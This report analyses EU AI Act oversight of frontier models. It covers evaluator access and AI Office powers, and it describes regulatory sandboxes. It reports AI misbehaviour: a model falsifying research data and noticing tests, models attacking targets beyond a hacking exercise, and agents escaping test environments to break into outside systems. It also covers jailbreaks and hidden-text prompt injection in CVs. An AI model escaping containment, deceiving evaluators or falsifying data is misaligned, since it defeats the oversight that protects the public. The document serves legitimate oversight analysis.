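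- **Level 2, state of the art:** also fine-tuning, output probabilities, the responses of safety filters and a detailed account of the company's test methods. This might suit a model that is much more capable than the last.
- **Level 3, more innovative:** also white-box access, detailed information about training data, full internal test reports and more than 20 business days. This might suit a major jump in ability, or a case where the release decision depends on the results.

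They regard Level 1 as the minimum under the code and Level 2 as "clearly within reach" for frontier companies. Part of their argument for the minimum is that the rule on testing after release requires giving evaluators the least restricted version of the model and its reasoning. They argue that evaluators should have the same access for the main assessment because the security risk is similar.

That argument is persuasive, but it is less certain that the access levels match the legal terms. Best practice depends on what providers accept, and they have often given evaluators much less than 20 business days. Level 1 therefore goes beyond common practice. It may also be too little, because the code requires model evaluations to be at least state of the art. A company that gave only Level 1 access to a much more capable model could fall short of that requirement, and the paper warns that best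 practice is not necessarily enough. Its account of what companies provide relies only on public information.

### What evaluators have had in practice

In November 2025, nine months before the Commission could enforce the rules, the Future of Life Institute checked eight developers against this part of the code. It found some outside testing at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese company Z.ai, but no mention of any for the Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba models it examined. Of the five companies that had used outside testers, all but Anthropic gave details of the deepest access they had allowed, and none of those four had gone beyond removing filters or safety training. In Charnock and colleagues' terms, this was all black-box access.

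The longest testing period was two to three weeks at OpenAI, three to five weeks at Google DeepMind and more than five weeks at xAI. The xAI figure conflicts with Charnock and colleagues' later statement that no frontier company appeared to have given evaluators more than 20 business days (four weeks). Outsiders cannot check the figure because it comes from xAI's own survey response, which did not name the evaluators. Google DeepMind did not name its evaluators either. OpenAI named nine, including Microsoft's red team, whose independence under the code is doubtful because Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI.

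miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects testing times for early 2026 from companies' system cards, the documents that describe a model's safety tests at release. An AI model did most of the research, with human spot checks. The table combines those figures with reports on two later OpenAI models. UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute, and CAISI is its American counterpart.

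| Model | Evaluator | Time | Access or outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AISI | 3 working days | Tested before release |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | One-week window | Tested before release |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | Not given | No formal assessment |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days | Two pre-release versions |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | METR | Not given | Version without safeguards, raw reasoning, some internal information |
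| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Apollo Research | 3 days | Visible reasoning on 2 of the days |
| GPT-6 Astra | SecureBio | Not given | Versions with and without safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra | Four red-teaming firms | Not given | Grey-box access to the safeguards |

Giving evaluators far fewer than 20 business days does not by itself breach the code, which offers that figure only as an example. Evaluators may need less time if they already have a suitable test, or more if they have to design one. Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long.

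Apollo reported that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated research task. An evaluator with time for only 100 runs would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about Astra in either direction, partly because the testing period was short and partly because the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo also had no access to the reasoning of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to use an older model, GPT-5.5, as the comparison for how often Astra noticed the tests.

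Outside testing before release can still uncover serious problems. UK AISI built a new test for Astra, based on recent cases of models attacking open-source software projects. The test gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra went after targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this fell to 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so UK AISI could not tell how far the result would apply to real systems.

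The Astra tests also suggest that deeper access may help evaluators find weaknesses. The four red-teaming firms could see which safeguard layer had blocked an attempt, but found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own testers, many of whom could also see the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits. The comparison is imperfect because the internal effort also used a great deal of computing power and the card does not report both sets of results against the same severity criteria.

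### Why companies limit access

Companies have good reasons to be careful about giving evaluators access. A version without safeguards could help a dishonest evaluator carry out a cyberattack, and a leaked list of successful jailbreaks would help other attackers. Grey-box access can expose trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues cite research that used output probabilities to work out details of a model's size and architecture. An evaluator that works for several companies could also unintentionally pass know-how between them. Security matters more as models improve. OpenAI rates Astra as its first model with "Critical" cyber capability and encrypts its internal copies.

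Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries already manage similar risks. Companies can keep the weights on their own servers, give evaluators temporary accounts with access only to what they need, log everything they do, and show the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. Confidentiality agreements add a legal penalty for leaks. These measures seem sufficient for most Level 2 access, which companies have already provided in part. The case for Level 3 is weaker because Charnock and colleagues found no example of outside evaluators getting white-box access to a closed model, and some of the tools that would protect company secrets are still too slow or cumbersome for routine use at scale.

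Testing time is a commercial problem as well as a practical one, because four weeks of testing can delay a release and staff have to support the evaluators throughout. The model may also change before release, so that evaluators test a different version from the one the public gets. One solution is to start with an early version and repeat the most important tests on the final one. OpenAI gave GPT-5's evaluators both versions. Charnock and colleagues also suggest standard terms, so that companies do not have to negotiate each test from scratch, and one staff member to coordinate the testing.

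For now, developers usually decide what access outside evaluators get, and that access has rarely begun more than a few weeks before launch (*Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026). The developer may also control what the evaluator can publish. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's approval of its report. METR considers it reasonable for companies to check for trade secrets and says that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions that relied on confidential information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Under the code of practice, evaluators can send details of their access directly to the AI Office, so it may learn more than the public.

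Even with generous access to a model, evaluators may not see what happens inside the company. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which its models had misbehaved internally. METR found this reassuring because it suggested OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. But a future model that caused fewer incidents might be either better behaved or better at avoiding detection. METR says ordinary testing before release cannot determine which, because that would take deep access to the company's internal systems.

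*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that evaluators work inside the company, where they could examine live systems and working practices without sensitive material leaving the building. The approach is still undeveloped, and the code does not require it. A company that refuses deeper access to an outside evaluator may still have to give it to the AI Office, which has its own legal powers.

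## What can the AI Office demand, and what has it demanded so far?

The AI Office can demand deeper access to a frontier model, including its weights, than outside evaluators have had in any public example. As of early December 2026, however, the only formal power it was known to have used was the request for information.

### From dialogue to fine

Most of the AI Office's contact with providers is informal. Since August 2025 it has held technical compliance dialogues, in which it discusses a company's tests and safeguards and presses for improvements. The European Commission calls these dialogues its "first tool of choice" and says the AI Office may use its formal powers where the talks are not sufficient.

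| Power | When the AI Office can use it | What it can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | When it needs information to assess compliance | Documents and answers by a deadline |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | When the answers to formal requests are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk | Its own test results |
| Measures (Article 93) | When necessary and appropriate, with a stricter condition for ordering new safeguards | Compliance, new safeguards, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model |
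| Fine (Article 101) | After an intentional or negligent breach, once the provider has had a chance to respond | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

Under Article 91, the AI Office can request the documents that the Act already requires a provider to keep, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company can choose which documents to hand over in an informal dialogue, but it risks a fine if it leaves something important out of its reply to a formal request.

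The AI Office can test a model itself on either of two grounds, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. The first is to check whether the provider is meeting its duties, but only after the Office has requested information under Article 91 and found it insufficient. The second is to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after an alert from the Scientific Panel. This ground covers only models with systemic risk but does not require an earlier request. In both cases the Office must consult the AI Board but does not need its consent.

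Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to meet its documentation duties, but it can order new safeguards against a systemic risk only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about that risk. If a provider's answer is worrying, the AI Office therefore has to test the model before it can order a better filter, or persuade the company to act voluntarily.

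The Commission can also restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The article does not require an evaluation before these stronger measures, although a court would probably expect good evidence that a withdrawal was necessary. Withdrawal or recall would do little about an open model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

Before ordering anything, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments that would address the risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter.

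The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the rules for models, failing to answer a request properly, refusing access for an evaluation or ignoring a required measure. The 3% limit is the higher of the two for any company with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission must take into account the provider's commitments, including those made under the code of practice. The Court of Justice of the EU can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

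The Commission does not have to take these steps in this order. It could fine a company for a misleading answer without testing its model, or begin with an evaluation if it suspected a systemic risk.

The AI Office can also act on information that doesn't come from the provider itself. It has opened a whistleblower tool for providers' staff, and the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets companies that build systems on a model complain if they believe its provider has broken the rules.

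### How the Scientific Panel can prompt action

The Scientific Panel, whose members the Commission appointed in June 2026, can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90 if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The alert must identify the provider's point of contact, describe the facts and give reasons.

After an alert, the AI Office informs the AI Board and may then use any of its powers over the model, but it does not have to act. The panel can also ask the Commission to send a provider a request for information, if the panel needs the information for its work and the request is proportionate. The panel cannot demand documents or test a model on its own authority, although the Commission can appoint its members as evaluators.

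In autumn 2026 the scientific panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. This is less formal than a qualified alert, which the Commission's account does not mention.

### What the AI Office could see in an evaluation

Article 92 mentions access through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) later set out detailed rules and entered into force on 10 August, two weeks before the first requests.

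Access may extend to:

- the model's weights and source code;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the model's internal state while it is running, which evaluators may inspect and modify;
- any level of access that the provider gives its own employees.

This covers all the model access in the deepest of the three levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed for outside evaluators. It also goes further, because a company's own staff may be able to use internal tools and unreleased safeguard settings that outsiders wouldn't know to ask for.

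The AI Office cannot demand all of this automatically. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, and the decision must specify the technical means, the parts of the model and the time limit. The Office can also set minimum technical requirements, such as how quickly the model responds and how many queries it can process. Without these, a company could formally comply by offering an interface too slow for evaluators to finish their tests. The regulation also forbids technical constraints that materially impede the evaluation.

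The Commission may require a provider to disable logging that could record the Commission's access to the model. Otherwise the provider could read the test questions, train the model on them or adjust its filters before a second round of tests. If it knew exactly what the evaluators had found, it could also start preparing its defence before they finished.

Switching off logs makes it harder for security teams to spot stolen accounts, though, and an unmonitored account with access to a frontier model's weights would be an attractive target for a foreign intelligence service. Evaluators also could not properly test safeguards that depend on logs, such as searches for suspicious patterns across a user's conversations. Under the regulation, the Commission can disable logging only as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation, so it might stop the company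 recording prompts but let it record who had signed in.

### Who may test on the Commission's behalf

The AI Office can run an evaluation with its own staff or appoint independent experts. It normally finds experts through a public call and can keep a standing list for later evaluations. It can appoint members of the Scientific Panel without a call, and can hire evaluators under the EU's ordinary procurement rules.

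To judge an expert's independence, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares ownership, management, staff or resources with a provider. It must also consider the expert's contracts with any provider over at least the 12 months before the evaluation, and any earlier evaluations the expert did for the Commission. Each expert must sign a declaration of interest, stay independent throughout the appointment and have adequate security arrangements.

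A recent contract with a company does not automatically exclude an expert from examining its models. A strict ban would exclude much of the available expertise, because experienced evaluators have often worked for the companies whose models they would examine. But a generous reading of the rule could leave a company's former contractor checking that company's claims. Apollo Research, for example, tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI in 2026, and one of its founders, Marius Hobbhahn, sits on the European Commission's Scientific Panel. If the Commission wanted Apollo to examine another OpenAI model within a year of that work, it would have to take the work into account.

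Providers can object in writing to an expert they think lacks the required independence or expertise, but they cannot veto the appointment. The Commission may end the appointment if the objection is clearly proven, if a change in the expert's circumstances seriously undermines their independence, or if the expert fails to protect confidential information.

### How quickly could the Commission stop a model?

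The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It also needs a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence suggests at first sight that the provider has broken the Act.

Because of this second condition, the Commission might be unable to issue an interim order if a model turned out to be dangerous even though its provider had followed the rules carefully, as there might be no apparent infringement. It would then need one of the measures in Article 93 or the provider's cooperation.

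A company might also challenge the power to order interim measures. The Act's original provisions on models do not mention such measures. They appear in the implementing regulation, which the Commission adopted to set out detailed procedures. Halting a release is a severe step for procedural rules to introduce, and a provider could argue in court that the legislators should have authorised it explicitly. The Commission could reply that a power to withdraw a dangerous model would be of little use if it could be used only after the damage was done.

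### An evaluation from decision to finding

In the earlier example, Halden's safeguards cut the advantage its model gave novices from 21 percentage points to 3, but in April 2027 a researcher published a jailbreak that got past the filter. Suppose Halden then repairs the filter, repeats its test and reports that the advantage is back to 3 points. The dates, results and turnover below are invented.

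In early May the AI Office asks Halden how it tested the repair. Halden says it tried the published jailbreak, which no longer worked. The AI Office asks about variants, but Halden's replies are vague. On 17 May the AI Office formally requests the test records, with a deadline of 7 June. The records show that Halden tried only a handful of variants, all written by the engineer who repaired the filter.

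The AI Office now has an answer, but not enough information to determine whether Halden has met its duty to mitigate the risk. This gives it grounds for an evaluation. It consults the AI Board and issues its decision on 5 July. Halden must provide access from 19 July to 27 August to:

- the public version of the model, with its current filter;
- a version without the filter or refusal training;
- the filter's response to each prompt, so that testers can see what it blocked and why;
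- enough capacity for 50,000 queries a day.

Halden must also stop recording the content of the testers' prompts. The AI Office does not ask for the weights in its decision, since it wants to know whether a safeguard works and can find out without them. It could more easily justify access to the weights if it suspected that Halden had trained the model to perform badly in tests.

The Commission's preferred expert tested a model for Halden under a paid contract in January, which is within the 12-month period, so the Commission chooses someone else from its standing list. Halden objects that the replacement's university receives money from a rival of Halden's, but the Commission reviews the funding and keeps her.

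With rewritten jailbreaks, novices using the public version complete 17 percentage points more of the tasks than the comparison group. The model without safeguards gives them a 22-point advantage, close to Halden's figure of 21. The results support Halden's estimate of what the model can do and contradict its claim about the filter. They do not prove that anyone has used the model to make a weapon, or that the practice tasks are a good measure of the real danger.

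The AI Office concludes that there is serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. In September it opens a structured dialogue, and Halden offers to limit detailed biology help to vetted users and to have outsiders test every later change to the filter. The Commission can make those commitments binding and close the matter.

If Halden refuses, the Commission can order safeguards, and if Halden ignores the order, the Commission can open proceedings to fine it. The Commission then sends Halden its preliminary findings, and Halden has at least 21 days to reply in no more than 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence. Halden can see the evidence against it, though only its outside lawyers and experts may read some of the confidential material. With a turnover of €2 billion, Halden could face a fine of up to €60 million.

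The process from the jailbreak to the end of testing takes more than four months, and the public can use the model throughout unless the Commission orders interim measures. The AI Office determines most of that duration, because the law sets no standard length for the request or the evaluation. The office could move much faster in an emergency, but formal proceedings could take much longer. The Commission has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine, and each request for information or access restarts that period, though the total normally can't exceed ten years.

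### The first requests

Before August 2026, the Commission depended on developers giving it access voluntarily. IAPP reported that OpenAI had given it access to a new model, while Anthropic was under pressure to provide access to Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that the Commission would ensure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once its powers began. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President responsible for technology, said that information requests and, where necessary, access to models would "become mandatory", Agence Europe reported.

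The first formal requests followed on 24 August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received them. Most of these companies were not necessarily frontier developers. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which is based on an interview with Virkkunen, more than 30 companies were asked about copyright, and only some developers of the "most advanced" models also had to answer questions about safety and security.

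Virkkunen said the security request did not go to every provider because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them. Whether a company received a request is therefore not a reliable sign of whether the AI Office was satisfied with it or suspicious of it.

Virkkunen returned to the requests in two speeches in October. On 9 October she told the Scientific Panel that the first ones had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. On 14 October, in Dublin, she named their subjects as "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", as quoted by Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Together with the August interview, the speeches give a reasonable picture of what the AI Office wanted to know:

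- **Security:** how companies protect their models and physical infrastructure, how they prevent people or an AI from stealing a model, and whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.
- **External evaluation:** how much access outside evaluators receive, and what companies do with safety recommendations from outside.
- **Monitoring:** how companies watch the use of a model once it is available to the public.

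Answers to the questions on external evaluation could fill gaps in what system cards report about evaluators' time and access. If several developers answered, the AI Office could compare their practices and decide whether, for example, three days of testing was adequate. The companies would still be describing their own practices, but they could now be fined for a false answer.

Mätzler notes that the document was titled "Simple request for information". Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on their duties under Article 55. In EU competition law, a "simple request" is the milder of two kinds. A company can be fined for a misleading answer but not for failing to reply, unless the Commission follows up with a binding decision. Euractiv describes a similar sequence under the AI Act, in which the Commission would send a second request before fining a company for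 not replying. Article 101 of the Act does not distinguish between the two kinds of request, so the Commission may be taking the milder approach by choice.

In August the Commission confirmed recent contacts with OpenAI and Anthropic about cybersecurity but would not say whether they were on the list of recipients, according to *More than 30 AI companies were covered*. Mondaq (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had received requests, with questions on how they tested for cybersecurity risks, how they stopped models from taking unsanctioned actions and what they did when a model broke out of its test environment.

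### The summer incidents and the follow-up questions

AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed on 31 July that its models had gained access to three outside organisations during testing (Fortune, 2026). JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026) reports that both companies informed EU officials.

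The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, set up by the UN General Assembly, examined the OpenAI case in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel's default explanation is neglect of basic cybersecurity practices. It considers a second possibility more serious, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. Better isolation of the test environment would address the first problem but might only contain the second for a while, since a more capable agent could find weaknesses its developers had missed.

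The AI Office sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the documents they had provided voluntarily insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as relayed by both Constantin and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) also reported that the Commission had demanded information from the two companies. The Scientific Panel helped with further questions that autumn.

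The AI Office later asked the companies about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed in their risk assessment, safety and security practices. These questions suggest that it still needed this information. Uuk adds that the Commission wanted information about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

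Each question covers something that a voluntary report on one incident could easily omit. A company might describe its best-known failure and leave out five smaller ones. Without the total number of incidents, the AI Office could not tell whether the Hugging Face breach was a rare accident or the most visible case of a common problem. The effect on the EU matters legally because the Act defines systemic risk partly by its impact on the EU market. The companies' answers about changes would show whether they had reconsidered their risk estimates or had only repaired the weakness.

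Formal requests can also lead to an evaluation. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can test the model for compliance. Gaps in voluntary documents are not enough by themselves, because Article 92, which covers evaluations, refers to information gathered through formal requests under Article 91.

Internal records and interviews might be more useful than an evaluation for investigating these incidents, however. Tests could show whether a model tends to look for ways out of an isolated environment, but they would reveal less about how a company had configured that environment in July, who received the warnings or how quickly staff responded. The Commission says it can question company staff during investigations.

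### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

Both incidents happened while the companies were testing their models, and the Act contains exemptions for research and testing before release. Constantin reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents, and Bot Mutiny also describes legal experts as divided. Virkkunen said on 9 October that the existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

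The case for an exemption starts with the definition of a general-purpose AI model, which excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A model not yet on the market would therefore fall outside the category to which Articles 55 and 92 apply. Article 2(8) separately excludes research, testing and development activity before a model goes on the market, and this wording seems to cover an incident during an internal test.

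Article 2(8) has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, but this may not help the Commission much. The Act defines such testing as a planned trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. A company that meant to keep its agent in a simulation could say it never started a real-world test. It could also argue that legislators chose to regulate products, not laboratories, and that a fine should not rest on a strained reading of the law.

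However, two of the Act's duties make more sense if it covers at least part of what happens before release. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use, and the word "development" would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. The duty to notify the Commission can also arise long before anyone outside the company can use the model.

The Commission can also rely on its guideline that versions from one large pre-training run count as the same model. If OpenAI had already released one version and was testing another from the same run, the Commission could argue that the model was already on the market during the test. The company would reply that the guidelines do not bind the courts, and that an experimental version can behave very differently from the released one. The Commission's argument would fail for a model from a new pre-training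 run.

A narrower argument does not depend on the Act covering the test itself. The Act requires OpenAI and Anthropic to secure the models they have on the market and assess their risks. A serious escape during testing is evidence about how well the company understands and controls its technology. The AI Office can reasonably ask whether a released model has the same tendency, or runs on infrastructure with the same weakness, even if it could not punish the company for the test.

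The Commission's position is therefore fairly strong when it asks questions about released models. It would be weaker if the Commission tried to fine a company for the escape itself, particularly if the model was new and unreleased. Either company could also object that it disclosed its incident before 2 August, when the Commission's power to impose fines began. Only the Court of Justice can settle these points, and it would need a case to do so.

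The exemption could matter most for a model that a company never sells. Under Recital 97, the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and people's rights are not affected. A developer could keep its most capable model for its own research and argue that the Act did not apply. If that model broke into another organisation's systems, the argument might fail because people's rights were affected, but it might not if the victim were a company and no personal data were at stake. Other laws, such as those on computer crime, would still apply.

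### No evaluation announced so far

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced any Article 92 evaluation or opened any public proceedings for a fine. In August, Regnier said the process was only at the stage of requests for information. In its account of the Scientific Panel's meeting on 23 November, the Commission refers to "first enforcement actions" but describes only requests.

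The AI Office could have begun an evaluation privately. The implementing regulation does not require the Commission to announce an evaluation or to publish a decision opening proceedings. A company might also prefer to keep the evaluation private, particularly if it expected the AI Office to find nothing wrong.

In their November open letter, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain urged the Commission to move faster and follow the requests with the rest of its powers, from evaluations to market removal and fines. They have a point about evidence, since answers from OpenAI and Anthropic cannot independently confirm that their safeguards work. But the AI Office had held its powers for only four months, and a company could easily overturn the result of a hasty evaluation in court. Holding back would be harder to defend if the companies' answers proved inadequate and the office still did not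 test their models.

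## What can a regulatory sandbox test?

A regulatory sandbox can test whether an AI system meets the AI Act's requirements before it goes on sale, while an authority supervises and advises. A frontier model cannot enter a sandbox unless it is part of an AI system, and the exit report a company receives is not a certificate.

Articles 57 to 60 of the Act contain the basic rules. The Commission published a draft of the detailed rules in December 2025 and adopted the final version on 10 November 2026. The preamble to the final version appears in Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2487* (2026), an entry in a Norwegian database of EU law.

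### Who gets in, and what it costs

Any provider can apply with a proposed project. The European Commission's draft *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025) accepted only systems that were not yet on the market or that the provider was about to modify substantially. Authorities choose between eligible projects by considering whether the company faces a real legal or practical difficulty, how much regulators would learn, whether the public would benefit and how innovative the system is. Under the final rules, a new safety measure can count as the innovation, so an ordinary product with an unusual safeguard could qualify.

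Small and medium-sized companies with an office in the EU get priority for sandbox places. They and public bodies take part free of charge unless the project causes exceptional costs. Larger companies may have to pay what their participation costs the authority. A frontier developer could easily afford that but might struggle to get a place, because authorities can limit the number of participants to what their staff can handle.

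The draft set no maximum duration for projects. A project's length would depend on its complexity, the authority's resources and how much of the conformity assessment it covered.

Under the draft, authorities would also have had to consider a proposal's "economic viability". The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, objected in its *Formal comments on the draft Commission Implementing Regulation* of March 2026. It pointed out that the AI Act contains no such criterion and that authorities might be unable to apply it. The preamble to the final regulation mentions a proposal's maturity but not its economic viability.

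### One recruitment tool, from application to exit report

The French firm in the first section's example, here called Corvel, built a recruitment tool on Halden's model. Its dates and test results are invented. The deadlines come from the December 2025 draft and could differ from the final ones.

Corvel applies to the French sandbox on 6 September 2027. The authority has three months to decide, and Corvel could appeal a refusal. The authority accepts the project because many companies, like Corvel, must show that a product is accurate and robust even though another company made the model inside it.

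Corvel and the authority then agree a sandbox plan. The plan must state the project's objectives, its end date, the legal requirements it will examine and whether it involves personal data. It must also describe any real-world trial and, where the risks justify it, a procedure for handling serious incidents. Neither the Act nor the draft prescribes particular tests or a pass mark. Under the European Commission's *Article 58*, however, sandboxes should help develop ways of testing qualities such as accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

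The plan runs from 10 January to 9 July 2028 and includes four tests:

- **Accuracy:** experienced recruiters rank 4,000 past applications, and Corvel compares their rankings with the tool's.
- **Discrimination:** Corvel compares how often the tool shortlists equally qualified men and women.
- **Manipulation:** Corvel adds hidden text to 200 CVs, instructing the model to rank the applicant first.
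- **Human oversight:** Corvel plants 40 bad rankings to see whether recruiters notice them.

Corvel runs the tests itself under the authority's supervision. In the first round, the tool agrees fairly well with the recruiters, and the recruiters catch 31 of the 40 planted errors. But the tool shortlists 30% of the men and only 21% of the women, and the hidden text works in 38 of the 200 CVs. Corvel stops the model from seeing career breaks and adds a program that strips hidden text from documents. In the second round, the tool shortlists 29% of the men and 27% of the women, and the hidden text works in six CVs.

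Two employers then use the tool for eight weeks on 600 real applicants, with recruiters making every decision. A trial of this size can reveal common faults but may miss rare ones. If the tool badly misjudged one applicant in 1,000, the trial would have a 55% chance of including no such case.

On 1 June Halden announces that it will soon retire the version of the model that Corvel tested. Corvel and the authority have until 9 June, 30 days before the project is due to end, to agree an extension. They extend the project by two months, and Corvel repeats the tests on the new version. The authority must deliver the exit report by 9 November, 14 months after Corvel applied.

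Corvel could have run the trial without joining a sandbox. Article 60 allows real-world trials of high-risk systems for up to six months, extendable by another six. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the amending law, Article 60 has also covered some regulated products, such as medical devices, since July 2026, and a new Article 60a lets member states allow trials of others, such as cars. But outside the sandbox, Corvel would have had no exit report and no special protection from fines.

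### What the documents contain

| Document | Who writes it | Technical content |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox plan | The company and the authority together | Planned activities, requirements to examine, safeguards and any real-world trial |
| Written proof | The authority, if the company asks for it | Types of development and testing completed, requirements evaluated, and whether the company finished the project |
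| Exit report | The authority | The same information, plus results, legal questions and their solutions, useful benchmarks, serious incidents and lessons |

The exit report could contain detailed test evidence, but the draft required little. Unlike the code of practice's rules for Model Reports, the draft set no minimum number of test samples to include, so an exit report could give the result that hidden text worked in six of 200 CVs without including any of the CVs. The authority must still keep records of the project, and the draft required it to give market surveillance authorities further information on request.

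Outsiders may see little of this. Under *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, the authority can publish the full report only if the company agrees, and the Commission also needs the company's agreement to read it. A company with a bad report has a reason to refuse. The draft separately let authorities publish non-confidential key findings. The EDPS asked the Commission to clarify whether they could do so when a company had refused to let the full report be published.

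### What the exit report is worth

Corvel cannot sell its tool based on the exit report alone. It must still carry out a conformity assessment. According to the final regulation's preamble, leaving a sandbox does not count as approval to sell the system or create any presumption of conformity.

Market surveillance authorities and notified bodies must still take the report and the written proof "positively into account", to speed up conformity assessment "to a reasonable extent". Corvel assesses its own tool, so the report would mainly help it with technical documentation and any later inspection.

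A notified body would be involved if the product were, for example, a medical device that requires outside assessment. Suppose the exit report showed that the manufacturer had tested the device on scans from three hospitals. The notified body might accept those results without asking for a repeat, but it would still have to decide whether the hospitals were representative. If the manufacturer had since replaced the underlying model, the notified body would have good reason to ask for new tests.

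The instruction to take reports into account "positively" makes less sense if a report describes a serious unsolved problem. The Act gives no guidance for that case. The safest reading is that the report can save the assessor time but cannot replace the assessor's own judgement.

Authorities can also invite notified bodies to take part in a sandbox, where appropriate. This would let assessors learn about the tests early. But an assessor who had helped design a test might find it harder to criticise later, and under the final regulation, taking part must not compromise the notified body's other duties.

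### What the authority can stop, and when it can issue fines

The authority keeps its normal powers during the project. If testing reveals a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the company must reduce it. If that is impossible, the authority can suspend the tests or the company's participation, temporarily or permanently, and must inform the AI Office. For example, if Corvel's tool had continued to shortlist far fewer women, the authority could have blocked the trial with real applicants. The draft also allowed a suspension if a company broke the terms of its plan.

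The EDPS found the draft unclear here because it used both "suspension" and "termination", so it asked the Commission to confirm that authorities must report temporary suspensions as well as permanent ones. It also wanted sandbox authorities to consult the bodies that protect fundamental rights, since risks to those rights can justify a suspension. The final preamble provides for those bodies to take part "as appropriate".

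A company that follows its plan and the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the AI Act. It also cannot be fined under other laws if the authority responsible for them helped supervise the system and gave guidance. The company remains liable for damage, so an applicant harmed by Corvel's tool could still sue.

This protection helps Corvel mainly during the trial with employers and under data protection law. The Act largely exempts testing before sale, apart from real-world trials, but data protection law applies from the start.

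Corvel's 4,000 past applications, for example, contain personal data that employers collected for another purpose. Article 59 allows sandbox participants to reuse such data for certain systems in the public interest, in areas such as health and energy. A commercial recruitment tool would probably not qualify, so Corvel would need another legal basis under data protection law. The EDPS asked the Commission to state the need for a legal basis explicitly and to make sandbox plans specify the types of personal data involved. The final preamble gives data protection authorities a supervisory role but does not mention this requirement. It applies anyway, but a start-up might wrongly assume that the sandbox authority had dealt with it.

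### How well do sandboxes suit frontier models?

Sandboxes are for AI systems, so Halden could enter a chatbot, an agent or a recruitment tool but not the model alone. Testing one product can also reveal little about the model inside it. The tests in Corvel's project measured how the model handled CVs, but provided no evidence about whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or whether Halden protects it against theft.

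Some weaknesses come from the model and appear in many products. The EDPS gave bias and hallucination (plausible but false output) in large language models as examples. It warned that sandboxes organised only by sector might miss the underlying causes, and suggested adding sandboxes for particular technologies. A sandbox for language models could, for instance, compare how the same model responds to hidden instructions in CVs, medical records and legal documents. The final preamble mentions sandboxes for specific sectors but not specific technologies.

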